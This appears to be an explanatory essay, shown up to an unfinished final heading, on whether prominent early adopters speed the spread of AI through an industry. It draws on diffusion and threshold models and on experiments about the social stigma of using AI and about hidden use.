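# Do prominent early adopters predict how fast AI spreads through an industry?

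## The question and the terms it needs

Diffusion research is the study of how new products, practices and ideas spread through a population. Anthropologists, rural and medical sociologists and marketing scholars have worked on it. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the field's standard textbook, Rogers (1983) counted 3,085 publications. Researchers have long disputed how far the choices of the first people to adopt something shape everyone else's.

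AI has revived the dispute. When a famous film director, a leading law firm or a respected programmer publicly adopts AI, as Martin Scorsese did with his AI partnership, observers often conclude that the rest of the industry will soon follow and that job losses will come soon after. They usually reason that people of high standing make the technology respectable.

The reasoning has four steps. First, a prominent adopter (a person or organisation widely known and respected in an industry) starts using AI early, and others in the industry see it. Second, this reduces the stigma of AI, meaning the loss of respect, work or customers that a person expects or suffers for using it. Third, more people start using AI because they have less to lose, so uptake (the share of people or firms using AI, whether or not they say so) rises faster than it otherwise would. Fourth, substitution follows, meaning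 that AI does work people used to do and the industry needs less human labour for the same output.

Any of the links can fail while the others hold. Colleagues may treat a celebrated director as a special case whose reputation can survive choices that would damage theirs. Stigma may fall but uptake barely change, because the main obstacles in that industry are price, quality or contracts. Or uptake may rise while firms keep their staff and produce more. Even if each of the three links after the first had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, all three would hold only about one time in three.

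The stigma link is also hard to measure, because disclosure, which is saying publicly that one uses a technology, can rise while uptake stays the same. If a prominent adopter makes it safe to admit to using AI, the first people to speak up will be those who were already using it, and a survey or trade paper could easily count them as new adopters.

"Respectable" could also describe either an innovation or the standard by which people judge it. Rossman (2009), in *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and The Diffusion of Legitimacy*, separates innovations, which are concrete products and behaviours, from institutions, the abstract schemas by which people judge whether an innovation is legitimate. A prominent adopter might therefore win acceptance for one tool or one use, such as planning shots, without changing the general standard that people should make creative work. Others would then feel free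 to copy that use but very little else.

### Causing and predicting

People often confuse whether prominent adopters cause faster uptake with whether they predict it. A prominent adopter causes faster uptake if the industry would have adopted AI more slowly had that person not adopted it. A prominent adopter predicts faster uptake if a forecaster who hears the news is right to expect more speed than before, whatever the reason. Prediction is enough for a forecaster, but a company deciding whether to pay for an endorsement needs to know whether it would cause faster uptake.

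Prominent early adopters could predict a tool's spread without causing it. Suppose a tool becomes much better and cheaper. Famous people may adopt it first because they have money and staff to experiment with, and because vendors court them. The rest of the industry follows a year later because the tool is good. The early adoption was a sign of the tool's quality, but the tool would have spread just as fast without it.

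Conversely, an endorsement might give uptake a small push everywhere and still be a poor signal, because almost every industry has one. The signal's value depends on how much more often it appears before fast uptake than before slow uptake. Suppose a famous adopter turns up early in 90% of the industries where AI goes on to spread fast and in 80% of those where it spreads slowly. A forecaster who put the chance of fast spread at 50% should raise it to about 53% after seeing a famous early adopter. If the second figure were 30%, the forecaster should raise it to 75%.

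The second figure is harder to obtain, since few people record which celebrities championed innovations that failed. *The Bass Model*, a teaching note on forecasting by Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn, describes the same problem with sales data. Most of the historical record covers innovations that succeeded, so forecasts based on it are too favourable. This bias is probably stronger in anecdotes about famous pioneers than in sales figures.

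### Who the early adopters are

The cumulative share of adopters, plotted over time, usually forms an S-shaped diffusion curve that climbs slowly, then fast, then levels off. Rogers explains this shape by conversation among peers. Adoption speeds up as each new adopter tells others, then slows after about half have adopted, because few people are left who don't already know. He places the heart of the process between roughly 10% and 25% adoption, and thinks that diffusion is probably impossible to stop after that.

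Rogers sorts adopters by when they adopt, using the average adoption date and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely dates spread around that average. The first 2.5%, who adopt more than two standard deviations before the average, are innovators. The next 13.5% are early adopters, followed by the early majority (34%), the late majority (34%), and laggards, the last 16%. He admits that the boundaries are a conceptual device, since people differ in innovativeness by degrees.

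These labels can be assigned reliably only in hindsight. Rogers notes that the scheme has trouble with innovations that have not reached everyone, which is a serious problem for a forecaster. Suppose 16% of an industry uses AI today. If everyone eventually does, today's users are the innovators and early adopters. If uptake stalls at 20%, most of the people who will ever adopt have already done so, and the most recent arrivals belong to the late majority. Calling someone an early adopter of AI therefore requires a forecast about the rest of the industry.

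"Early adopter" differs in meaning from "opinion leader", "hub" and "prominent adopter", though commentators use the terms interchangeably. An opinion leader is someone whose advice colleagues seek in person. In *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, Watts and Dodds (2007) stress that opinion leaders in this sense are not public figures such as Oprah Winfrey, the American television host, whose effect on opinion they class as mainly media influence. A hub is someone with an exceptionally large number of social ties. Watts and Dodds distinguish how many people someone knows from how many that person influences on a particular issue. A prominent adopter is known and respected across the industry, including by thousands of people he or she will never speak to.

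In a legal market, these four could easily be different parties. The early adopter might be a small practice in a provincial town that bought the software in its second year on sale. The opinion leader might be a senior associate whom colleagues ask about research tools, the hub a partner who sits on a dozen committees, and the prominent adopter a firm whose name appears in the newspapers.

Researchers can identify opinion leaders by asking the members of a group whom they go to for advice and counting the nominations, a method that Rogers regards as highly valid. Being well known outside the group does not make someone an opinion leader by this measure. Among 1,307 Brazilian farmers interviewed in 1966, 6% scored high and 78% had almost no opinion leadership.

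Rogers found that opinion leaders adopt ahead of their followers where a group's norms favour change. Where the norms do not, opinion leaders are not especially innovative, and the first adopters meet suspicion and often disrespect. In Colombia, opinion leaders in the more progressive villages were more innovative than their followers, while those in traditional villages were only slightly so. An industry with strong stigma against AI resembles the traditional villages. The colleagues whose advice counts there are likely to hold back, and a famous person who adopts AI early may lose standing before it can improve the technology's reputation.

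People also tend to take advice from others like themselves. Rogers says this slows diffusion, because new ideas circulate among the elite without reaching anyone else. But it can also protect people from copying choices that don't suit them. He cites a Dutch farming community in which 38% of farms were smaller than fifty acres but only 3% of the opinion leaders ran farms that small. Machinery was profitable on the large farms, and the small farmers copied it, though they would have done better growing horticultural crops. Status can therefore lead people to copy adopters whose circumstances differ from their own, as the prominent-adopter claim requires, but the choice may suit them badly, which is a reason to expect some of them to abandon it.

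### A model of the curve

Estimating how much a famous adopter could speed up the spread of AI requires a model of how fast products spread. The most widely used comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass, in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Bass assumed that the timing of a first purchase depends on how many people have already bought. He tested the model on eleven consumer durables, and it predicted the timing of peak sales well.

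Let F be the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t. The Bass model is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F).

The factor (1 − F) is the share who have yet to adopt, and (p + qF) is the rate at which each of them adopts. The coefficient p represents outside influence, a constant tendency to adopt regardless of how many others have. The coefficient q represents imitation, whose effect grows with F. At the start F is near zero, so p accounts for nearly all of the rate. Later, qF becomes the larger term.

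Multiplying out gives a growth rate of p + (q − p)F − qF², which is largest when F = (q − p)/2q. Solving the equation for time puts that moment at

t = ln(q/p)/(p + q),

provided that q is larger than p. If p is larger, growth is fastest on the first day and falls from then on, which Lilien and colleagues illustrate with blockbuster films.

Forecasters often take p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year as averages for past products, figures usually credited to Mahajan, Muller and Bass in *Diffusion of New Products* (1995). With these values, adoption grows fastest after ln(0.38/0.03) / (0.03 + 0.38) ≈ 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual users have adopted. The table shows what happens when each coefficient changes. The last row covers a burst of publicity that doubles p for one year and then fades.

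| Case | p | q | Fastest growth | Share of eventual users after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average product | 0.03 | 0.38 | 6.2 years | 33% |
| Outside influence doubled | 0.06 | 0.38 | 4.2 years | 52% |
| Imitation raised by a tenth | 0.03 | 0.418 | 5.9 years | 36% |
| Outside influence doubled in year 1 only | 0.06, then 0.03 | 0.38 | 5.5 years | 41% |

A famous endorsement fits best in p, because it reaches people through the media rather than through colleagues, and they can respond to it before any colleague has adopted. Doubling p shortens the wait by two years. But p already includes every other outside influence, such as advertising, press coverage, sales calls and the usefulness of the product. To double p, one endorsement would have to match all of these combined, every year. The one-year burst seems a more realistic upper limit, and it brings the peak forward by about nine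 months.

The stigma argument could also work through q. If people who use AI feel free to talk about it, each of them has more influence on colleagues, and imitation strengthens. Raising q by a tenth moves the peak by less than four months, because imitation has little effect until a fair number of people have adopted. Less stigma might also bring in people who would otherwise never have adopted, raising the ceiling of the curve whether or not its timing changes. The basic model leaves out this third possibility because it assumes a fixed number of eventual users.

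These effects are hard to tell apart in real data. The simplest statistical method that Lilien and colleagues describe needs at least four periods of adoption figures, and they warn that good estimates come only after several observations, which is years after an endorsement made at launch.

Rogers wrote that adoption follows an S-curve because opinion leaders adopt and tell others, after which adoption takes off. Watts and Dodds (2007) reply that the S-curve does not imply this, since the Bass model produces the same shape in a uniform population with no leaders, hubs or celebrities. They add that leaving special individuals out of a model does not prove that they are unimportant in reality.

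With the average coefficients, uptake grows by 3.6 percentage points in the first year and by 9.8 in the fifth, even with no prominent adopter. If a celebrity happened to adopt in year two, a before-and-after comparison would credit the celebrity with all of the faster growth, even though it would have happened anyway. Evidence for an effect has to show that uptake rose faster than the curve already predicted, or faster than in a similar industry that had no such adopter.

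Several of the model's assumptions fit a stigmatised technology badly. The basic version lets everyone come into contact with everyone else, and it counts only favourable word of mouth, so it can't represent a backlash. It also gives each contact the same chance of persuading someone. Watts and Dodds (2009), in *Threshold Models of Social Influence*, contrast this with models in which a person waits until enough others have adopted. They also note that peers, role models, media organisations and celebrities may each exert a different kind of influence.

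Roman and Bertolotti (2026) argue in *Toward a new AI winter* that existing diffusion models, including those of Rogers and Bass, cannot adequately capture the spread of AI, which is highly uneven and runs through many fields at once, with feedback between users and firms. One of the few quantitative studies they find covers a single American higher-education institution, where AI adoption outpaced the classical benchmarks by a factor of 2.34. The dates in the table are therefore poor forecasts for any industry adopting AI now. Comparing the table's rows is more useful, since it shows how strong and how lasting an endorsement would have to be to move the curve by more than a few months.

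## How strongly people are penalised for using AI

A prominent adopter can reduce the stigma of AI only if people are penalised for using it. Researchers have tested this mainly by asking people to judge identical work or identical workers, changing only whether AI is mentioned. Most found a penalty, though its size depends heavily on who is judging and what the task is.

### How observers judge AI users

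*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments with more than 4,400 participants. Dolan (2025) describes each one in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In the first, 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and colleagues to see them as lazier, less competent and easier to replace, and said they would be less willing to disclose the tool. In the second, 1,215 people rated fictional employees who had received help from AI, from another source, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less diligent and less competent than both other groups, whatever the employee's age, gender or job.

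In the third experiment, 1,718 people played hiring managers, knowing that their own pay would depend on the performance of the candidate they chose. They chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never used it. Managers who did not use AI tended to choose candidates who did not use it either, while managers who used it often were more likely to prefer the daily users. In the fourth experiment, 1,006 people assessed candidates for manual tasks, such as writing notes by hand, or digital tasks, such as sending personalised emails. The penalty disappeared for the digital tasks, and participants thought AI users were slightly better suited to them.

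In the University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett also found that people criticised others far less for using AI to write code or organise schedules than for using it for social tasks, where they took it as a sign of caring less. Stigma therefore probably has further to fall in an industry that sells personal expression than in one that sells working software.

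Professionals also rate their peers lower for using AI. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at the Johns Hopkins health system to read one of three accounts of a physician treating a patient with diabetes. They rated the physician's clinical skill, on a scale from 1 to 7, at 5.93 when the physician used no AI, 4.99 when the physician used AI to check a decision, and 3.79 when AI was the main decision-making tool. The penalty for using AI as a check was less than half the penalty for using it as the main tool. The survey went to about 4,000 people in August 2024 and answering was voluntary, so the sample may not be typical even of that hospital system.

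The same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for accurate assessment (4.30 out of 7) and a version customised for their institution as more useful (4.96), yet they thought less of colleagues who used AI. A prominent adopter who shows that AI works would not reduce this part of the stigma, because these clinicians already believed that it helped.

Some people will pay to punish AI users. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, had one group count emojis in a grid, with or without the help of a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots). A second group of 491 people in the UK could then spend their own money to destroy the first group's £1 bonuses, with no gain to themselves. On average, they destroyed 36% of the bonus of people who had used the model for every task, and they destroyed more as use increased. Some participants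 in such games destroy money for no reason, so not all of the 36% is a response to AI. The task also makes AI use look worse than it usually would, because effort was the whole point and the model did all the work.

Their participants punished people who said they used no AI more harshly than people whose non-use they could observe, which suggests that they doubted the claims. But participants punished heavy users less when those users reported their own use than when participants observed it directly. Disclosure may therefore reduce the penalty for heavy users, while people who use no AI struggle to prove it.

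### Whether fear of the penalty changes use

Such judgements slow uptake only if people expect them and change what they do. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested this in July 2025 by hiring 450 freelancers in the United States through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as bear, boat and truck. For each image, the worker chose a category, then saw an AI recommendation and could switch to it if it differed. Almog told the workers that the AI was right 85% of the time, which was better than any of them managed alone.

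Each worker earned $10 and could win a second job at double the pay. A human-resources specialist, also hired through Upwork, scored the workers, and a higher score improved the odds of rehiring. Almog assigned workers at random to three groups that differed only in what the specialist would know:

- In the private group, the specialist saw only the worker's final accuracy.
- In the public group, the specialist also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer.
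- In the third group, the specialist saw both figures, and Almog had also assured the specialist that all candidates had a solid track record.

He told every worker what the specialist would see, and that the specialist would judge only their likely accuracy on the same AI-assisted task, so using AI should not have counted against them.

Workers whose reliance on the AI was visible switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for workers in the private group. Counting only the images where worker and AI disagreed, the shares were 56% and 64%. Final accuracy was also lower in the visible group, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. Observed workers spent about two seconds longer on their first answers but didn't get more of them right, and they were no more selective about which advice they rejected. When Almog randomly overrode 14% of the accepted recommendations in the private group's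 data, accuracy fell by almost exactly the same amount.

The assurance about track records made no difference, so Almog combined the two visible groups for these figures. Workers often said the assurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. This is only indirect evidence about prominent adopters, since Almog vouched for the workers and not the technology. But it suggests that the worry is hard to dispel.

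To find out what the workers feared, Almog let them choose one compliment for their public Upwork profile, on their effort, their skill, or their confidence in their own judgement. Confidence was the choice of 11.9% of the private group and 25.8% of the other groups, where workers believed the feedback would also show whether they had used more AI than average. Almog had also reminded these workers that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which may have caused some of the worry. But when given the option, about 30% of them asked him to leave the AI information out of their feedback.

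Workers did penalise each other for relying on AI, as they had feared. Almog asked rehired workers from the visible groups to score 20 real profiles of other workers, which showed accuracy and AI reliance. Part of their pay depended on how well a colleague they had rated highly then performed. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by about one point, and each extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Accepting three more AI recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than one wrong answer did. A revised version of *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) also estimated these effects separately for each of 93 evaluators. The effect of AI reliance was statistically significant for 70 of them, and negative for 69 of those 70.

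Almog's model uses these weights to determine when a worker should switch to the AI's answer. Let κ be the probability that the AI is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever her confidence in her own answer is below κ. If the evaluator penalises reliance, she should switch only when her confidence is below κ − λ, where λ is the penalty for one more unit of reliance divided by the reward for one more unit of accuracy. The workers' own scoring gives λ = 0.36. If κ is 0.85, a worker who expected that penalty would keep any answer she thought more than 49% likely to be right, so she would often reject advice that was more likely to be right than her own answer.

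The experiment also suggests roughly how much a prominent adopter could increase reliance on AI by removing stigma. If nobody had feared the evaluator, reliance would have risen from 26.2% to 30.5%. An endorsement that removed a quarter of the fear would raise it by about one percentage point. Almog thinks his results understate the problem in ordinary jobs, where evaluation criteria are vaguer. However, his workers were given the AI whether they wanted it or not, so he measured how much they used it, not whether they would adopt it. They also could not hide their use, as people can in most jobs, where the penalty may therefore reduce disclosure much more than use.

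### Who imposes the penalty, and whether it is shrinking

Reif and colleagues found that managers who used AI did not share the prejudice against it, and a study of software engineers shows the same divide more sharply. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, gave engineers identical code to review. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, break this penalty down by whether the reviewer had adopted AI. Reviewers who had not adopted it marked the author down by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.02 for those who had.

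Only 41% of the reviewers at that company, a large Chinese technology firm, had adopted AI. If adopters and non-adopters kept judging as they did, the average penalty would shrink by more than half once 80% had adopted. Uptake would then reduce stigma, whereas in the prominent-adopter argument reduced stigma leads to uptake. Both effects could operate at once and reinforce each other. But the first adopters may be people who never disapproved of AI. In that case, the remaining non-users would be harder to win over, and adopting AI would not by itself make them judge its users less harshly.

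In October and November 2025, Butler and colleagues ran an experiment with 447 engineers at Microsoft, 97.8% of whom used AI to generate code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, the researchers chose at random whether to label its author a junior or a principal engineer, and whether to say that the author had used AI. The AI label had no detectable effect on ratings of the author's competence (−0.034 on a standardised scale), and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one at the Chinese company. The principal-engineer label raised the same ratings by 0.178. On average, the engineers rated their comfort with disclosing their AI use at 6.17 out of 7.

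The result comes from one company that sells AI coding tools, and four of the seven researchers work there. The researchers did not check whether every reviewer noticed the label, and any who missed it could not have penalised the code for it. Reviewers mentioned AI without prompting in 28 of 238 pieces of feedback on AI-labelled code, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest, so some did notice. Schilke and Reimann expect the penalty to last. In thirteen preregistered experiments, summarised by Butler and colleagues, they found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less, even when they have used it only for proofreading. The loss of trust was smaller among evaluators who like technology, but it did not disappear.

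Some employers now push workers to use AI instead of penalising them for it. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that workers feel they must display their AI use even when it slows them down, and that some lie about how much it has helped. A lecturer quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) would keep quiet about an AI trial that went wrong, because some colleagues liked the technology too much to accept criticism of it. In such workplaces people risk their reputation by doubting AI, and there is little stigma around using it for a famous adopter to remove.

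*How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* (2026) cites evidence that coworkers may think less of people who use AI, even in organisations that encourage it. But *Inspired or entitled?* (2026) suggests that once AI tools are standard, coworkers learn less about a person from knowing that they use AI, and respond more to what the AI-assisted work achieves. So far, the evidence that the penalty is reversing comes from press reports and scattered remarks, and is weaker than the experiments that found a penalty. Most of those experiments, however, date from 2024 and 2025, when fewer evaluators used AI themselves.

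There is less evidence about how clients react to AI use. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) argues that freelancers have a particular motive to conceal AI use because public reviews and platform scores largely decide whether they find more work. Some people quoted in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* would tell colleagues, but not clients, that they use AI. Both works describe what workers fear from clients but don't measure clients' reactions. In film, the paying audience is in a similar position to clients, and its dislike of AI-made films could matter more to a director than other directors' opinions.

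None of these experiments involved a famous person. Reif told Dolan that the evaluators in her studies were giving first impressions of strangers, and that the penalty might be weaker for someone with an established reputation for hard work. People can judge a celebrated director's talent from decades of films, so they have little need to infer it from his use of AI. A film editor in her first year has no such record. If less established colleagues understand this, they will infer little about the risk to their own reputations from seeing the director keep his after adopting AI.

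### Hidden use

Many people keep quiet about using AI when they expect a penalty and can avoid it that way. TechRadar's *Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up* reports that nearly a third of AI users hide their use from their employers. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 53% of employees did not disclose their use, according to *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (Xia, Constantinides and colleagues, 2026). The surveys are too different for the lower figure to count as evidence of a decline. In the UK, almost one in ten workers have used an AI tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of, according to Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026).

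Workers also hide their AI use for reasons other than embarrassment. Woollacott (2026), in *Workers are so keen on using AI at work*, reports from the same Deloitte survey that many keep quiet because managers might conclude that AI could do their jobs. Cawley (2026), in *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses*, connects concealment among the young with the effort to hold on to a job. Others hide their methods to keep an advantage over colleagues, according to *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you* (Cawley, 2026). A prominent adopter who makes AI respectable would not remove either group's reason for hiding, and might frighten the first group by showing employers how much work AI can do.

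Xia and colleagues found another motive for hiding AI use when they interviewed 19 people in December 2024 and January 2025. The interviewees worked in fields including law, data science and the creative industries, and all used generative AI at work at least weekly. They saw the ability to remove every trace of AI from their work as proof of professional expertise. Someone who thinks this way hides AI use out of pride, and may see open use as clumsy. The sample is too small to show how common this attitude is.

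Concealment also hinders diffusion. Xia and colleagues concluded that it reduced workers' opportunities to learn from one another. People who hide their AI use don't take part in the peer conversation behind Rogers's S-curve, which lowers q in the Bass model. A prominent adopter might help by making ordinary users more willing to talk, though a higher q has little effect on adoption in the early years.

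### Telling disclosure from uptake

When people hide their AI use, it is hard to tell whether a prominent adopter has had any effect. Ling, Kale and Imas (2025), in *Underreporting of AI use*, note that survey estimates of AI use differ by up to 40 percentage points within the same setting. To find out why, they asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers' use. This technique, called indirect questioning, relies on people being more candid about others than about themselves. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025), Imas reports that about 60% admitted to using AI, while almost 90% said that their peers used it. Since the respondents and their peers belong to the same population, the two figures should be similar.

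The researchers then described the gap to a second group of students and asked them to explain it. The University of Chicago's *Are students hiding their AI use?* reports that most pointed to shame and the fear of seeming incompetent. Imas believes that true use is close to 90%. KQED suggests that students may instead overestimate how much their peers use AI, perhaps because they see a few classmates with a chatbot open and assume that everyone does the same. The second group's answers could not settle the matter, because those students were also guessing why others had answered as they did. True use could lie anywhere between the two figures.

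This uncertainty could easily be larger than the effect of an endorsement. Suppose 60% of an industry uses AI and two-thirds of the users admit it, so a survey records 40%. A famous figure then endorses AI, and nine in ten users now admit it. The next survey records 54%, though nobody new has started using AI. With the average coefficients of the Bass model, uptake never grows by more than about 11 points in a year, so a forecaster would mistake this 14-point rise for unusually fast adoption. If Imas is right about the students, complete honesty alone would raise reported use from 60% to 90%. At the average pace, actual use would take more than four years to make the same rise, even if everyone eventually adopted AI.

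Asking respondents about their colleagues' AI use as well as their own helps to separate greater use from greater willingness to disclose it. If people report using AI more after an endorsement but their estimates for colleagues stay flat, they are probably just more willing to disclose their use. If both rise, use may have grown, but the endorsement might also have led people to assume that more of their colleagues use AI. Records of actual use, such as software logs, avoid this problem, though an employer's logs miss workers who pay for their own tools.

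Imas points out that people may also overstate their AI use where employers encourage it, and so report more use for themselves than for their peers. Hale's workers, who exaggerate how much AI helps them, fit this pattern. In an industry like theirs, a celebrity's endorsement could raise reported use among people who hardly use AI.

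## How one adopter's choice can change others' choices

Surveys and software logs may show that AI use rose after a prominent person adopted it, but they can't show whether colleagues were responding to that person. Answering that requires a model of how people react to one another's choices. Unlike the Bass model, threshold models allow for both people who adopt AI on their own and people who wait until others have adopted it.

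### Granovetter's crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines a person's threshold as the share of a group that must act before that person will. At that point, the person begins to see more benefits than drawbacks in acting. The main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. The stigma of using AI plausibly also falls as more people use it, since it is easier to shun one illustrator for using AI than to shun half the profession.

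Suppose each of 100 people in a square has a threshold, the number of rioters they must see before they join in, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts rioting, the person with a threshold of 1 joins, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaced the person with a threshold of 1, the average threshold would rise only from 49.50 to 49.51, but the riot would end with one participant because nobody would be willing to be the second.

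Granovetter concludes that it is risky to infer what people want from what their group does. Newspapers would describe the rioting crowd as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, though 99 of the 100 people are the same. The example also makes it harder to credit the riot to the person who broke the window, since that person was in both crowds. Only the rioting crowd had someone who would join after seeing just one person act, and no reporter would have noticed that follower. An industry without such people could have a celebrated pioneer and still not change.

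This crowd is an extreme case, because each person's choice depends on one particular predecessor. Granovetter showed how easily the chain breaks. Suppose 100 people are drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. There is a 37% chance that nobody in the crowd has a threshold of 0, and a 14% chance that exactly one person does but nobody has a threshold of 1. Just over half of such crowds therefore end with one rioter or none.

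Real people don't follow such exact rules, and a little inconsistency makes the outcome less fragile. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) reports simulations of groups of 100 people with an average threshold of 25. When people followed exact rules, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest did not. When each person instead had a probability of joining that rose smoothly as participation approached and passed their threshold, the groups converged on full participation within about 25 rounds. Groups of 1,000 took about ten rounds, while groups of ten were still hard to predict after 100 rounds.

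Adoption spreads more reliably in larger groups because someone usually joins before their threshold is met and fills the gap left by a missing person. A large industry should therefore depend less on any one adopter than Granovetter's crowd does, whether that adopter is a celebrity or the unnoticed person who goes second. In a single office, adoption could still either spread or stall.

### Tipping points

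Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If uptake is r in one period, it is F(r) in the next, and it stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 potential rioters whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25. When the thresholds are close together, few people are willing to start and the riot stays small. As he widened the spread, the final number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 once the standard deviation passed about 12.2. Beyond that point, just enough people have low thresholds for the riot to grow until the large group in the middle joins in quick succession.

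Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, worked out how many committed people it takes to start such a cascade. In their model a share ρ₀ adopts regardless of what others do, and everyone else has a threshold. When these thresholds form a symmetrical hump centred on one half, final uptake ρ solves

ρ = ρ₀ + (1 − ρ₀)(3ρ² − 2ρ³).

If the committed share is below one-ninth, uptake stalls somewhere short of 25%. If it is above one-ninth, everyone eventually adopts.

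Suppose a famous adopter persuades another 2% of an industry to use AI regardless of what others do. If 5% were already committed, the equation gives a rise in final uptake from about 6% to 9%. If 10% were already committed, final uptake rises from 17% to 100%. The endorsement has a much larger effect in the second case only because more of the industry was already committed.

One person can't supply the committed share alone, since one-ninth of a 10,000-person industry is more than 1,100 people. The one-ninth figure also depends on the assumed thresholds. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), experiments and simulations by Centola and colleagues typically put the tipping point for social conventions at 20–30% of a population. A forecaster would need to know how thresholds are distributed in the industry, which is hard to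 observe before people act.

Even with that knowledge, the outcome would be uncertain close to the tipping point. Ishikawa and Fontanari show that in a finite population, chance differences in people's thresholds can make the same committed share lead to either a full cascade or a stall. The range of committed shares where either outcome is possible shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the population, so it is ten times wider for a profession of 1,000 people than for one of 100,000.

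### What stigma adds

A small model shows what happens when stigma helps to set people's thresholds. It is only an illustration, and its numbers describe no real industry. Suppose the benefit b that people would get from AI is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that a person adopts if

b > c + s(1 − vx).

Here c is the ordinary drawbacks of adopting AI, such as the price, the training and the risk of poor results, and s is the stigma when nobody is seen to use AI. Uptake is x, and v is the share of use that other people can see. Stigma therefore falls as visible use grows, and disappears if everyone uses AI openly.

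Some evidence supports that last assumption. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) reports an experiment with written scenarios in which people expected more regret after choosing AI than after choosing a human expert. The difference was smaller when AI use was presented as the norm.

Because benefits are spread evenly, the share of people whose benefit exceeds any given level is one minus that level. Uptake therefore settles where x = 1 − c − s(1 − vx), which rearranges to

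x = (1 − c − s) / (1 − sv).

If c = 0.2, s = 0.5 and v = 1, only the 30% of people in the industry whose benefit is above 0.7 adopt at first. Their example cuts stigma from 0.5 to 0.35, which raises uptake to 45%. Stigma then falls again and uptake rises to 52.5%. Each later increase is smaller, and uptake settles at 60%.

| Case | c | s | v | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% |
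| Less stigma | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 67% |
| Lower ordinary cost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 80% |
| Half of all use hidden | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Half hidden, less stigma | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Half hidden, lower ordinary cost | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 53% |

When all use is visible (v = 1), cutting ordinary cost by 0.1 raises uptake three times as much as cutting stigma (s) by 0.1. The lower cost makes adoption easier by the full 0.1 for everyone. When uptake is 60%, the stigma cut makes adoption easier by only 0.04, because colleagues who use AI openly have already removed most of the stigma. Each new adopter then makes adoption a little easier for the next, which multiplies the direct effect by 1/(1 − sv). The multiplier is 2 when s is 0.5, so the cost cut adds 20 percentage points to uptake. It falls to 1.67 when s is 0.4, so the stigma cut adds about 7. A prominent adopter who makes AI more respectable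 in an industry where most people already use it openly would therefore have little stigma left to remove, and a vendor that halved its price could easily have more effect.

If half of all use is hidden, uptake falls to 40%, because hidden users don't reassure anyone else. Stigma then matters almost as much as ordinary cost, as the last two rows show. A prominent adopter who persuaded every hidden user to be open would raise uptake from 40% to 60%. But visible use would rise from 20% to 60%, so an observer who counted only open users would think uptake had tripled when it had grown by half.

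The 40% figure assumes that people who hide their use feel the full stigma, perhaps because they fear discovery. If they instead escape it entirely, half of all users face stigma and half face none. If people weigh those odds before adopting, uptake settles at 63%, slightly more than with full openness. Almog's freelancers relied on AI less when an evaluator could see their use, and he cites a similar finding about Senegalese taxis, where digital payments spread more slowly because other people could observe the data. Open use reassures colleagues but also exposes the user to stigma, which a celebrity may be one of the few people able to withstand.

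In the model, with the starting values in the table, one extra adopter in an industry of 10,000 people eventually brings in about one more. A celebrity whom everyone treated as equal to 100 ordinary colleagues would bring in about 100 people, or one percentage point. The effect is modest because benefits are spread evenly, so no large group is on the verge of adopting. If most people's benefits were close together, the industry could have a tipping point like the one that Ishikawa and Fontanari describe. The same people with the same technology could then settle at either low or high uptake. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* credits Schelling, who was working on similar models at about the same time as Granovetter, with the finding that one population can have several equilibria.

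### Well-connected people in simulated networks

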